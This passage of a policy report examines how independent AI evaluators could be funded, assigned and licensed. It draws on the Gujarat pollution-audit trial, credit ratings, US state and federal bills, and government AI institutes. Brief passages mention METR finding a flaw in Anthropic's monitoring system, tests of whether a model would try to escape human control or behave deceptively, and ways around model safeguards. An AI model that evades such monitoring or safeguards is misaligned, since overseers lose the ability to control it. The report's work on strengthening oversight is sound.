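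The market also remains concentrated. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023, though only 67 per cent of those for asset-backed securities. More competition might not help while issuers choose the agency. Press coverage reproduced in *ESMA public response annex* describes a study in which the association of US insurance regulators compared confidential ratings of insurers' investments with its own office's scores. Smaller agencies' ratings were notably higher on average. Kroll, one of those agencies, called the research statistically unsound.

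The SEC can keep a credit rating agency out of part of the market. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports the SEC's doubts about whether Egan-Jones, a small firm, had the resources to rate government debt "with integrity". But an issuer can still shop among the agencies that remain.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about changing who chooses and pays evaluators comes from pollution control. In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits by auditors the plants hired and paid. The system had safeguards that AI policy papers now recommend: the state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors who filed false reports.

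By 2009, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a reformed system with four parts:

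1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
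4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the ordinary system. The difference is clearest in the readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant.

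| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported most plants as just inside the limit, where a report would attract little attention. They reported 93 per cent of particle readings as legal, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The reforms reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the trial.

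About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a fall of 28 per cent. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group raised the estimate. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

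The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of these plants because the state board was likely to penalise them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases below one and a half times the limit.

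The trial tested the four parts as a package because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor in the reformed system got the new terms at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side.

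The experiment showed that auditors report more truthfully under the combined reforms. It did not test whether a fund can resist pressure from the companies that finance it, because the researchers had raised the money for the study and the plants did not pay into the central pool.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and back-checks in 2012, but it needed the high court's permission and did not introduce the system until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie helped fund the trial, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the on-site back-checks were still missing four years later. Officials checked the reports themselves. They did not explain why they had left out the back-checks, but 3ie suggests that the reason was limited staff and money or the influence of existing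 auditors.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but had changed nothing by 2019. Neither had an existing body of third-party auditors to reform. In August 2025, national rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment the general method for environment audits. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, so owners may keep some choice of auditor.

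### What would carry over to AI evaluation

An administrator could assign evaluators to AI developers and pay them a fixed fee without waiting for better tests. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, because some underpaid evaluators might cut corners, as auditors did in Gujarat.

Random assignment would be harder, because it needs a large group of qualified evaluators. Gujarat's plants used 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. An AI fund might find four evaluators that can test a model for dangerous cyber skills, and only one or two after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A three-year assignment that the developer could not end would preserve much of the evaluator's independence without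 requiring a new evaluator to learn the systems every year.

Back-checks work for AI only when the question has a repeatable test. In the hypothetical network-attack case, a second laboratory could run the same attempts on the same version of the model. But if the true success rate is 20 per cent and each laboratory makes 25 attempts, chance alone could make their results differ by up to about 22 percentage points in 95 per cent of comparisons. With 400 attempts each, the margin falls to about 6 points. A fund that wants to catch careless evaluators therefore has to pay for tests with many more than 25 attempts.

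Paying evaluators for accuracy is less suitable for AI. The colleges in Gujarat measured pollution with a standard method, so the researchers could treat the colleges' readings as the truth. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A bonus for matching a second team's results would reward evaluators for agreeing with that team, even if both were wrong.

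An AI evaluator also often needs the developer to supply the model, the computing power and the internal records, whereas an auditor who enters a plant can take a water sample. A developer that can't choose its evaluator could still give an unwelcome one less help. The developer may also know when a test is coming. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates and could have run their filters for the audit, which is one reason to leave back-checks unannounced. An unannounced check of an unreleased AI model would require the evaluator to have permanent access to it.

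Even an accurate AI evaluation may change little if no authority acts on it. In Gujarat, the board was already punishing extreme polluters before the audits improved.

### Four ways to fund a check

Other fields have separated payment from choice to different degrees. Kalkar and colleagues compare several funding models, including three of the four below.

| | Who is charged | Who sets the amount | Who assigns the work | Who can stop the money |
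|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and broker-dealers, by law | The board, with SEC approval | The board chooses which audits to inspect | Lawmakers or the SEC, but not the companies |
| UK skilled-person review | The firm under review | Whoever appoints the reviewer agrees the cost | The regulator orders the review; the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer | The firm has little chance to, because the review is compulsory |
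| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Meta | The board selects cases from users' appeals | Meta, by not adding to the trust |
| Philanthropic grants | Donors | Donors and the evaluator | The evaluator, if the developer gives access | The donor, usually at renewal |

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. The act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Companies that do not pay the board's fee face legal action, but the fee funds supervision of auditors rather than the audits themselves. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors periodically, even though three former SEC chairmen had testified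 in favour of this. The PCAOB is good evidence that a law can make unwilling companies pay a fee, but not that it can stop companies from paying their own auditors.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense. The authority can appoint the reviewer itself, so that the firm pays without choosing, or it can let the firm appoint one. A firm that appoints its own reviewer can't avoid the review, but it has some of the same opportunity to look for a lenient reviewer as a bank seeking a rating. Lawmakers who borrow this model for AI would therefore have to specify who appoints the evaluator as well as who pays.

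Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years, and Meta has added money since. The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. Meta therefore cannot directly dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision or take back money already in the trust. But it can let the money run out, and the board has no other major funder.

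Grants allow evaluators to study questions that no developer would pay for. But in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropic support too unpredictable and small for regular evaluation of the leading models. Some donors also have a stake in an AI company.

US drug regulation comes closer to what an AI fund would do. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and they cannot hire a different reviewer. But the companies still run the trials, so the regulator judges evidence they produced.

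### A compulsory pool with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues combine features of these models in a compulsory fund. It would operate as follows:

1. Companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected amount of evaluation work. A publicly accountable body approves the fund's budget and fees.
2. An administrator invites bids from designated evaluators. Each bidder submits a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods, and the evidence and access it would need.
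3. An allocation committee, whose members have fixed terms and recusal rules, first checks the plans for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. It compares prices only among bidders that pass, and may rotate the work among them.
4. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator has collected its data, delivered evidence that others can inspect, and submitted the final report.

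The administrator would belong to the organisation that designates evaluators but have its own governance, which would exclude both companies and evaluators. It would not need to see the findings, so it could not easily reward favourable ones. Evaluators would not earn more for finding more failures, either. They could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, which would remove the incentive that Arthur Andersen had.

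Stage payments can discourage an evaluator from following up on a surprise. The evaluator may change its plan if it documents and justifies the change, but a larger scope or budget needs further approval. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system through a setting that few outsiders would have known to put in a plan. Each contract could let the evaluator spend some of the money, perhaps 15 per cent, on unplanned investigation without further approval.

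The design also gives the allocation committee much of the power it takes from developers, so evaluators who once tried to please a developer may now try to please the committee. Gujarat's software avoids this by giving nobody discretion over assignments, but it does not have to match rare skills to very different tasks. The committee could similarly screen bids for quality and then draw the winner at random from those that pass.

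The fund's budget has five parts. The largest pays for ordinary evaluations. A *protected reserve* pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents, and checks that a company has fixed a problem. Documented events or evidence would trigger its use, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto it. Without the reserve, an administrator short of money might drop back-checks first, and the Gujarat scheme went without them for years. The other three parts cover shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

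### A voluntary fund through the Frontier Model Forum

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would bring companies together and provide the initial money, for example by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million a year on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

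The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, as in the compulsory design. An independent nonprofit would run it, with input from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate after a set period. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the nonprofit Meridian Institute originally managed it. Outside management also reduces the antitrust risk when competitors pool their money. Koivula and Tlaie add a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. However, a voluntary fund would have trouble punishing a company that can leave.

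The formula would raise contributions automatically as the industry grows. But a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company has less capital spending than one that builds data centres, so it could contribute much less even if their models are similar. Somebody also has to decide how much of a company's spending counts as general-purpose AI, and if each company decides for itself, it can lower its own bill.

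A voluntary fund would still be better than letting each developer hire its own evaluator, as the White House accord does. Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta's trust depends on the company's goodwill. A voluntary fund would have the same weakness, especially if one company supplied most of the money.

### A budget in which one developer pays 60 per cent

Suppose a fund collects $50 million a year, with $30 million from the leading developer and $20 million from all the others combined. Administration, security and reporting cost a fixed $8 million. The remaining $42 million pays for 14 evaluations at $3 million each, of which six cover the leader's models and eight cover its competitors' models.

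If contributions are voluntary, the leader can leave after a damaging report. The fund then has $20 million, or $12 million after fixed costs, which buys four evaluations. Its income falls by 60 per cent, but the number of evaluations falls by 71 per cent. The other developers would have to raise their contributions by 60 per cent, to $32 million, to keep the eight evaluations of their own models. They therefore have a reason to urge the fund to settle its dispute with the leader. The leader may not need to leave, since withholding a fifth of its contribution would cancel two evaluations.

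If the law makes the contribution compulsory, the leading developer owes $30 million a year even if it dislikes the report. It could still refuse to pay and go to court. During an 18-month dispute, the fund would be missing $45 million and could afford only four evaluations a year. Payment in advance reduces this risk, but the developer could still dispute the next bill.

A reserve of $60 million would replace the leader's contribution for two years.

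| | Annual income while the leader does not pay | Evaluations per year | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no reserve | $20 million | 4 | No recovery unless someone else pays |
| Voluntary, two-year reserve | $20 million, plus $30 million from the reserve | 14 | Falls to 4 after two years |
| Compulsory, no reserve, 18-month dispute | $20 million | 4 | Returns to 14 if the fund wins |
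| Compulsory, two-year reserve, 18-month dispute | $20 million, plus $30 million from the reserve | 14 | Stays at 14 if the fund wins, with $15 million left before back payments |

If contributions are voluntary, the reserve only delays the leader's influence. Evaluators hiring staff on three-year contracts would worry from the first day about whether the leader would keep paying. A leader that stopped paying would probably also refuse access to its models. The fund would then need only $32 million a year to evaluate the other developers' models, and the reserve would last five years, but nobody would be testing the largest developer's models.

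If the leading developer has a legal duty to pay, the reserve covers the whole dispute and the developer gains little from delay. It can still lobby for a lower fee, argue that its work belongs in a cheaper band, or pay in full and obstruct the evaluator. A finding of insufficient evidence is a better remedy for obstruction than money.

This reserve has to be separate from the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for repeat tests, or a payment dispute with the leader would use up the money for checking the leader's models. They also want the law to require sufficient reserve capacity, but do not specify an amount. Saving 10 per cent of income each year would build up $60 million in 12 years, but would reduce the number of evaluations from 14 to 12 until then. If the whole sum were collected at the start, the leader's usual share would be $36 million, and that payment would have to be irrevocable,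 like those Meta paid into its trust.

The fund could instead cap each company's contribution at a third of the fund's income. If the other developers still paid $20 million, the leader could contribute only $10 million, and the fund could afford seven evaluations a year. Public money, which the Health Effects Institute also receives, could reduce the leader's share without shrinking the fund. Taxpayers would have to contribute $40 million a year for the leader's $30 million to make up only a third of the total. The fund could then afford 17 evaluations a year even if the leader left, three more than it could afford at the start.

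## Public designation of evaluators and the limits of government control

Before a fund can assign evaluators, somebody has to decide which ones are qualified. A public authority that makes this decision gains power over the process, and it may have political reasons to favour or punish a company. Several US states have passed or proposed laws on the subject since late 2025, many of which provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs).

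### From application to withdrawal

Kalkar and colleagues treat designation as continuing supervision, not a single entrance exam. Combined with the procedures in the state laws, it would run as follows:

1. The authority publishes its criteria. For now it can check an evaluator's technical expertise, its knowledge of the field in which the AI system will work, and its quality control. It can require validated test methods once researchers have developed them.
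2. The evaluator applies, describing its staff, its methods and the evidence behind them.
3. The authority checks the applicant's funding and governance for conflicts of interest. Staff who own shares in a developer, or whose immediate family do, may not evaluate that developer.
4. The authority approves the evaluator for specified work. Approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not extend to tests of cyber skills. Specialists can work together if one organisation takes responsibility.
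5. Reviewers re-examine some finished evaluations, including a random sample, those with the most serious consequences, and those that drew credible complaints.
6. The evaluator corrects minor faults by a deadline and repeats unsupported work at its own expense. Serious or repeated faults stop new assignments and can end the designation.
7. The evaluator can contest a decision to remove it.

Random checks work poorly when evaluators write few reports. If an evaluator writes four reports a year and one is unsound, checking one at random will miss it three times out of four. But with so few reports, the authority could read them all.

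Withdrawing an evaluator's designation is a credible threat only if other evaluators can take over its work. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after being indicted three years earlier, and many people feared that losing another large firm would leave too few to audit big companies. An AI authority with three qualified evaluators would face the same problem.

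### Why the authority should not run its own tests

Kalkar and colleagues want the designating authority to stay out of evaluation because designating evaluators while also testing models would create conflicts of interest. Suppose the authority tests the model in the invented network-attack case and reports a success rate of 10 per cent, and a private evaluator then finds 30 per cent. The evaluator may be right, but it needs the same authority to renew its designation. An authority that had missed a danger itself would also find it awkward to punish an evaluator for missing it.

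Officials who never test anything may lose the ability to recognise bad testing. The authority could hire inspectors with evaluation experience and pay a second evaluator to repeat doubtful tests. The US audit oversight board similarly inspects audits without carrying them out.

### What the states have passed

California has set rules for evaluators without requiring any developer to use one. Illinois requires audits but has no procedure for approving the auditors.

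| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Ohio HB 628 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits evaluators | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The same agency keeps a register | Nobody | Attorney general, who may delegate the task to an advisory council |
| Meaning of independence | No operational or management dependence on the assessed company, and no control by it | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no review of one's own work, no job talks during the audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to the attorney general |
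| Is evaluation compulsory? | No | No, but only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | No |
| Who picks the evaluator | The client | The client | The developer | The developer or the company deploying the system |

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending or removing IVOs by the start of 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

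Developers will help write the criteria for the organisations that assess them. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer groups and unions only "as appropriate", and the law does not require the working groups to have balanced membership. The agency could add that requirement, because it makes the final decision on the criteria.

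The bill was originally much more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version in which the attorney general would have designated private regulatory organisations for three years at a time. If one of them had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. A later version had a new commission designate the organisations instead. Legislators dropped the presumption and then the commission, so a developer now gains less from hiring an IVO.

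AB 1405 has the more precise conflict-of-interest rules. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not discuss a job with the client. If this law had covered METR's assessment, the evaluator who was negotiating with Anthropic would have had to give up either the talks or the assessment.

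An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them start negotiating as soon as their work ends. It also treats licensed accountants and their firms as independent if they follow their own profession's rules. This means large accounting firms don't have to satisfy two sets of rules, which may give them an advantage over small AI specialists.

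The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires independent audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits. The auditor must have access to staff with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The act does not prohibit a developer's former employees from auditing that developer, but the audit report must list everyone involved and their conflicts of interest.

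The audit is narrower than a safety evaluation. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with duties such as publishing and following a safety framework. But the developer writes the framework, including its danger thresholds. In the hypothetical case, an auditor could confirm that the leading developer had applied its 20 per cent limit correctly without assessing whether that limit was safe.

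The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted. An Illinois developer is not required to hire an IVO designated in California, though doing so would add some outside scrutiny of the auditor.

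Connecticut chose a small pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A research institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Participation is voluntary for companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the state sets the risk standards, and that verified companies can use their verification result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

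The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let evaluators propose the standards they apply. An applicant for a license would define an acceptable level of risk and explain how to measure it. The attorney general would license the applicant only for the risks where its plan is adequate. This departs from Kalkar and colleagues' principle that those who set rules should not apply them. It would also give developers a reason to look for the licensed evaluator with the loosest definition, although the attorney general could refuse definitions that are too weak.

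Evaluators could loosen a standard after getting a licence, because a change takes effect as soon as they notify the attorney general, who then has six months to reject it. Requiring advance approval for changes that loosen a standard would solve this, while still allowing evaluators to tighten one immediately.

Verification in Ohio would protect developers in court. If a verified system caused the kind of harm that the evaluator had checked for, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had, for example, acted recklessly or misled the evaluator, and that this had caused the injury. The evaluator could lose its licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of that kind, even if it had worked carefully. The attorney general could let the evaluator fix the problem first if the public interest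 required it. The risk of losing a licence gives evaluators a strong reason to be strict, but it could also drive good evaluators away from the most dangerous systems.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) page records committee hearings in March 2026. The bill had not passed by October.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to hire an IVO licensed by the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI would thus supervise evaluators while testing models itself, and developers would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

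Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill assigns licensing and oversight to an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department and places an evaluation duty on "very large" developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and mentions conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. It describes the audits as annual, whereas Kalkar and colleagues describe assessments every six months. Because the evaluation duty falls on developers, they would probably pick their own evaluators under this bill too.

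Moving licensing from CAISI's director to an Under Secretary would only partly separate it from evaluation, because both offices are in the Commerce Department. Under the bill, the department would develop evaluation methods through CAISI, license evaluators and test models, and its Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress passes it, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own, provided the federal audit and reporting rules are at least equivalent.

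The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

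Requiring a court's approval would limit arbitrary orders like the one that forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. The bill's definition of catastrophe is also less unusual than its critics suggest, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use similar thresholds of about 50 people or $1 billion in damage. But a court needs evidence, and without a licence requirement, that evidence could come from an evaluator whose competence and independence no public authority had checked.

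### Arguments over licensing

Fathom, an organisation that sponsored SB 813, makes the case for official approval in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Large companies that need an evaluator now call one of a few well-known names because they have no other way to judge competence. Shea Brown, who runs the evaluation firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell who is able to do the work. Brown would benefit from a system that identified qualified firms, but his description fits a market where buyers cannot easily check the judgement they are paying for.

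A licence also lets an authority discipline evaluators. A developer has little reason to complain about an evaluator that was too lenient, and the public may never learn of the mistake. But under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and audit firms may not punish employees who do so.

Opponents say that regulators cannot approve evaluators before there is agreement on what good evaluation is. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. An official list could make weak evaluators look reliable. AB 1405 requires a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on its register, but many buyers will probably treat a listing as an endorsement.

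The lack of standards is a better argument for limited licences than for no licences. An authority can already verify that an evaluator has no stake in its client, employs people with the right skills, and keeps records that others can inspect, but it cannot yet verify that the evaluator's test for deceptive behaviour works. A licence could cover the evaluator's independence and competence and require each report to state which of its methods lack validation.

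A voluntary system might also become compulsory in practice. Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute raised this risk in Ohio, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*. If insurers and buyers start requiring verification, a company could not realistically refuse it. That may be good for high-risk systems, but legislators would have created a requirement without debating which systems it should cover.

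Industry has also resisted the federal audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" and the demands for data. These objections apply more to compulsory evaluation than to licensing, and a company that holds them could still prefer licensed evaluators.

### Two government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves, as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute do. Both are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' fees, and their staff can work with classified information. But neither institute is independent in all the ways a private evaluator needs to be.

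Both get access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. A developer that dislikes the results can cooperate less next time, as it can with METR. But this is riskier with a government, which is also a customer and can change the law.

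The two institutes recruit from the same small field as private evaluators, including from developers. In 2024 the US institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the research organisation from which METR emerged. Governments usually pay less than developers, so an official may expect to earn much more by returning to a developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest placing the designation body outside government, partly to avoid public salary caps. They cite ABET, the nonprofit that accredits US engineering degrees, which publishes its criteria, uses expert reviewers and has a formal appeals process.

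CAISI both tests models and helps industry develop standards, and these duties can conflict. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. An office that defends American companies abroad may be reluctant to publish a finding that would help a foreign regulator restrict one of them. There is no public evidence that CAISI has held back such a finding.

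Political direction is easier to see in the choice of what to evaluate. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. That September CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The measurements may well be right, but the government had a commercial and diplomatic interest in the comparison. The Washington Examiner notes that CAISI exists because of a decision by Lutnick, and that the Great American AI Act would have established it in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise the centre without a vote in Congress.

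Britain changed its institute's remit in a similar way. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government can reasonably set priorities for a public research body, and national security is a good use of the institute's special access, but a person harmed by a biased system would need another evaluator.

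The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to make Britain the most attractive place for businesses adopting AI. It counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the checking of whether AI systems are trustworthy, but says independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026. In November the House of Commons business committee addressed independent verification in its report *Guardrails for growth*.

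A legislature could make a public institute harder to steer by giving it a multi-year budget, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish its test results and its reasons for choosing what to test. US courts may limit Congress's power to protect the director from dismissal by the president. The duty to publish would be more durable, because an institute that stopped testing a subject would have to explain why.

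Ohio's bill has some protections of this kind for its advisory council. Members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds. They also could not join an AI company or a licensed evaluator for a year after leaving the council. But the attorney general, an elected politician, would appoint every member and could remove them for reasons that include inefficiency.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

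Applying for a licence takes money and staff, and the organisations that already have both are the ones developers know best. If only those organisations qualify, licensing could legally protect the concentrated market it was supposed to improve.

Credit ratings show how this can happen. From 1975 the SEC gave certain agencies a special status that other rules relied on, but it published no formal criteria for granting that status. It admitted only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers then reduced the total to the original three. In 2006 Congress replaced this system with open registration and deadlines for decisions, and the number of recognised agencies rose to about ten. The three largest still dominate the market, however. Open registration removed a legal barrier but did not make issuers and investors trust the newcomers.

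An open register would therefore be only a partial remedy for AI. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis estimated that running the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Fees may not exceed the cost of administering the law. If 500 auditors shared the whole cost equally, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year, but if only 50 registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000. The state could base fees on auditors' revenue or cover part of the cost itself.

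Licences limited to particular risks help small evaluators more. Under Ohio's bill, a group of biologists could get a licence to assess biological risks without knowing how to test for cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues would also adjust the paperwork to the evaluator's size, so that a small firm could submit written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team. However, narrow licences can create small monopolies. If only one organisation qualifies to assess a particular risk, developers have no alternative and the authority can hardly revoke its licence.

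Connecticut's limit of five organisations is sensible for a trial but would be harmful in a permanent system, because a better evaluator would have to wait for one of the five to leave. The FRONTIER Act more usefully has the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, monitor whether the market has enough evaluation capacity. If capacity is short, Congress could phase in the duty to undergo evaluation instead of lowering the standard for a licence.

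Whether licensing favours large developers depends on who has to pay for evaluations. If an evaluation costs $3 million, that is 6 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $50 million, but only 0.06 per cent for one earning $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this problem by imposing the evaluation duty only on very large developers, and Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

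The objection is stronger against Ohio's voluntary system. A large developer could pay for verification and thereby gain a presumption against liability, while a small competitor with an equally safe product might be unable to afford verification. Ohio could remove that advantage by adopting California's rule, under which a court considers the audit along with the other evidence.

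## Bodies founded by the leading developers

California's law and Ohio's bill have public officials decide which evaluators are qualified. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would certify auditors and also write the standards those auditors apply. It would be a *self-regulatory organisation*, which an industry sets up to make and enforce rules for its own members. Some of these organisations answer to a government supervisor, but this one would not under the current plan.

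### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Harrison Dupré called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club" in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*. This overstates the Forum's powers, because it has no binding safety rules for its members.

The Forum is a nonprofit trade association funded by its members' fees. The member companies also supply its governing board, and a small staff does the daily work. At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but advisers cannot overrule the governing board. Membership is open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defines them, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects.

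The Forum mainly publishes short briefs and technical reports on subjects such as capability tests, safety frameworks and outside assessment, which draw heavily on the practices of its members' own experts. Since the members control the board, no outsider can make the Forum publish something the members dislike. A text that six competitors can all accept will also rarely go much beyond what the least willing of them already does, which may be why the Forum recommended third-party assessment only "where appropriate".

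The Forum has been more useful as a private channel between its members. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer that finds a way around a model's safeguards can therefore warn its rivals before criminals try it on their models. The public cannot tell how many warnings the companies have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research by outsiders and started with more than $10 million from members and charitable donors.

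### Plans for a Standards Authority

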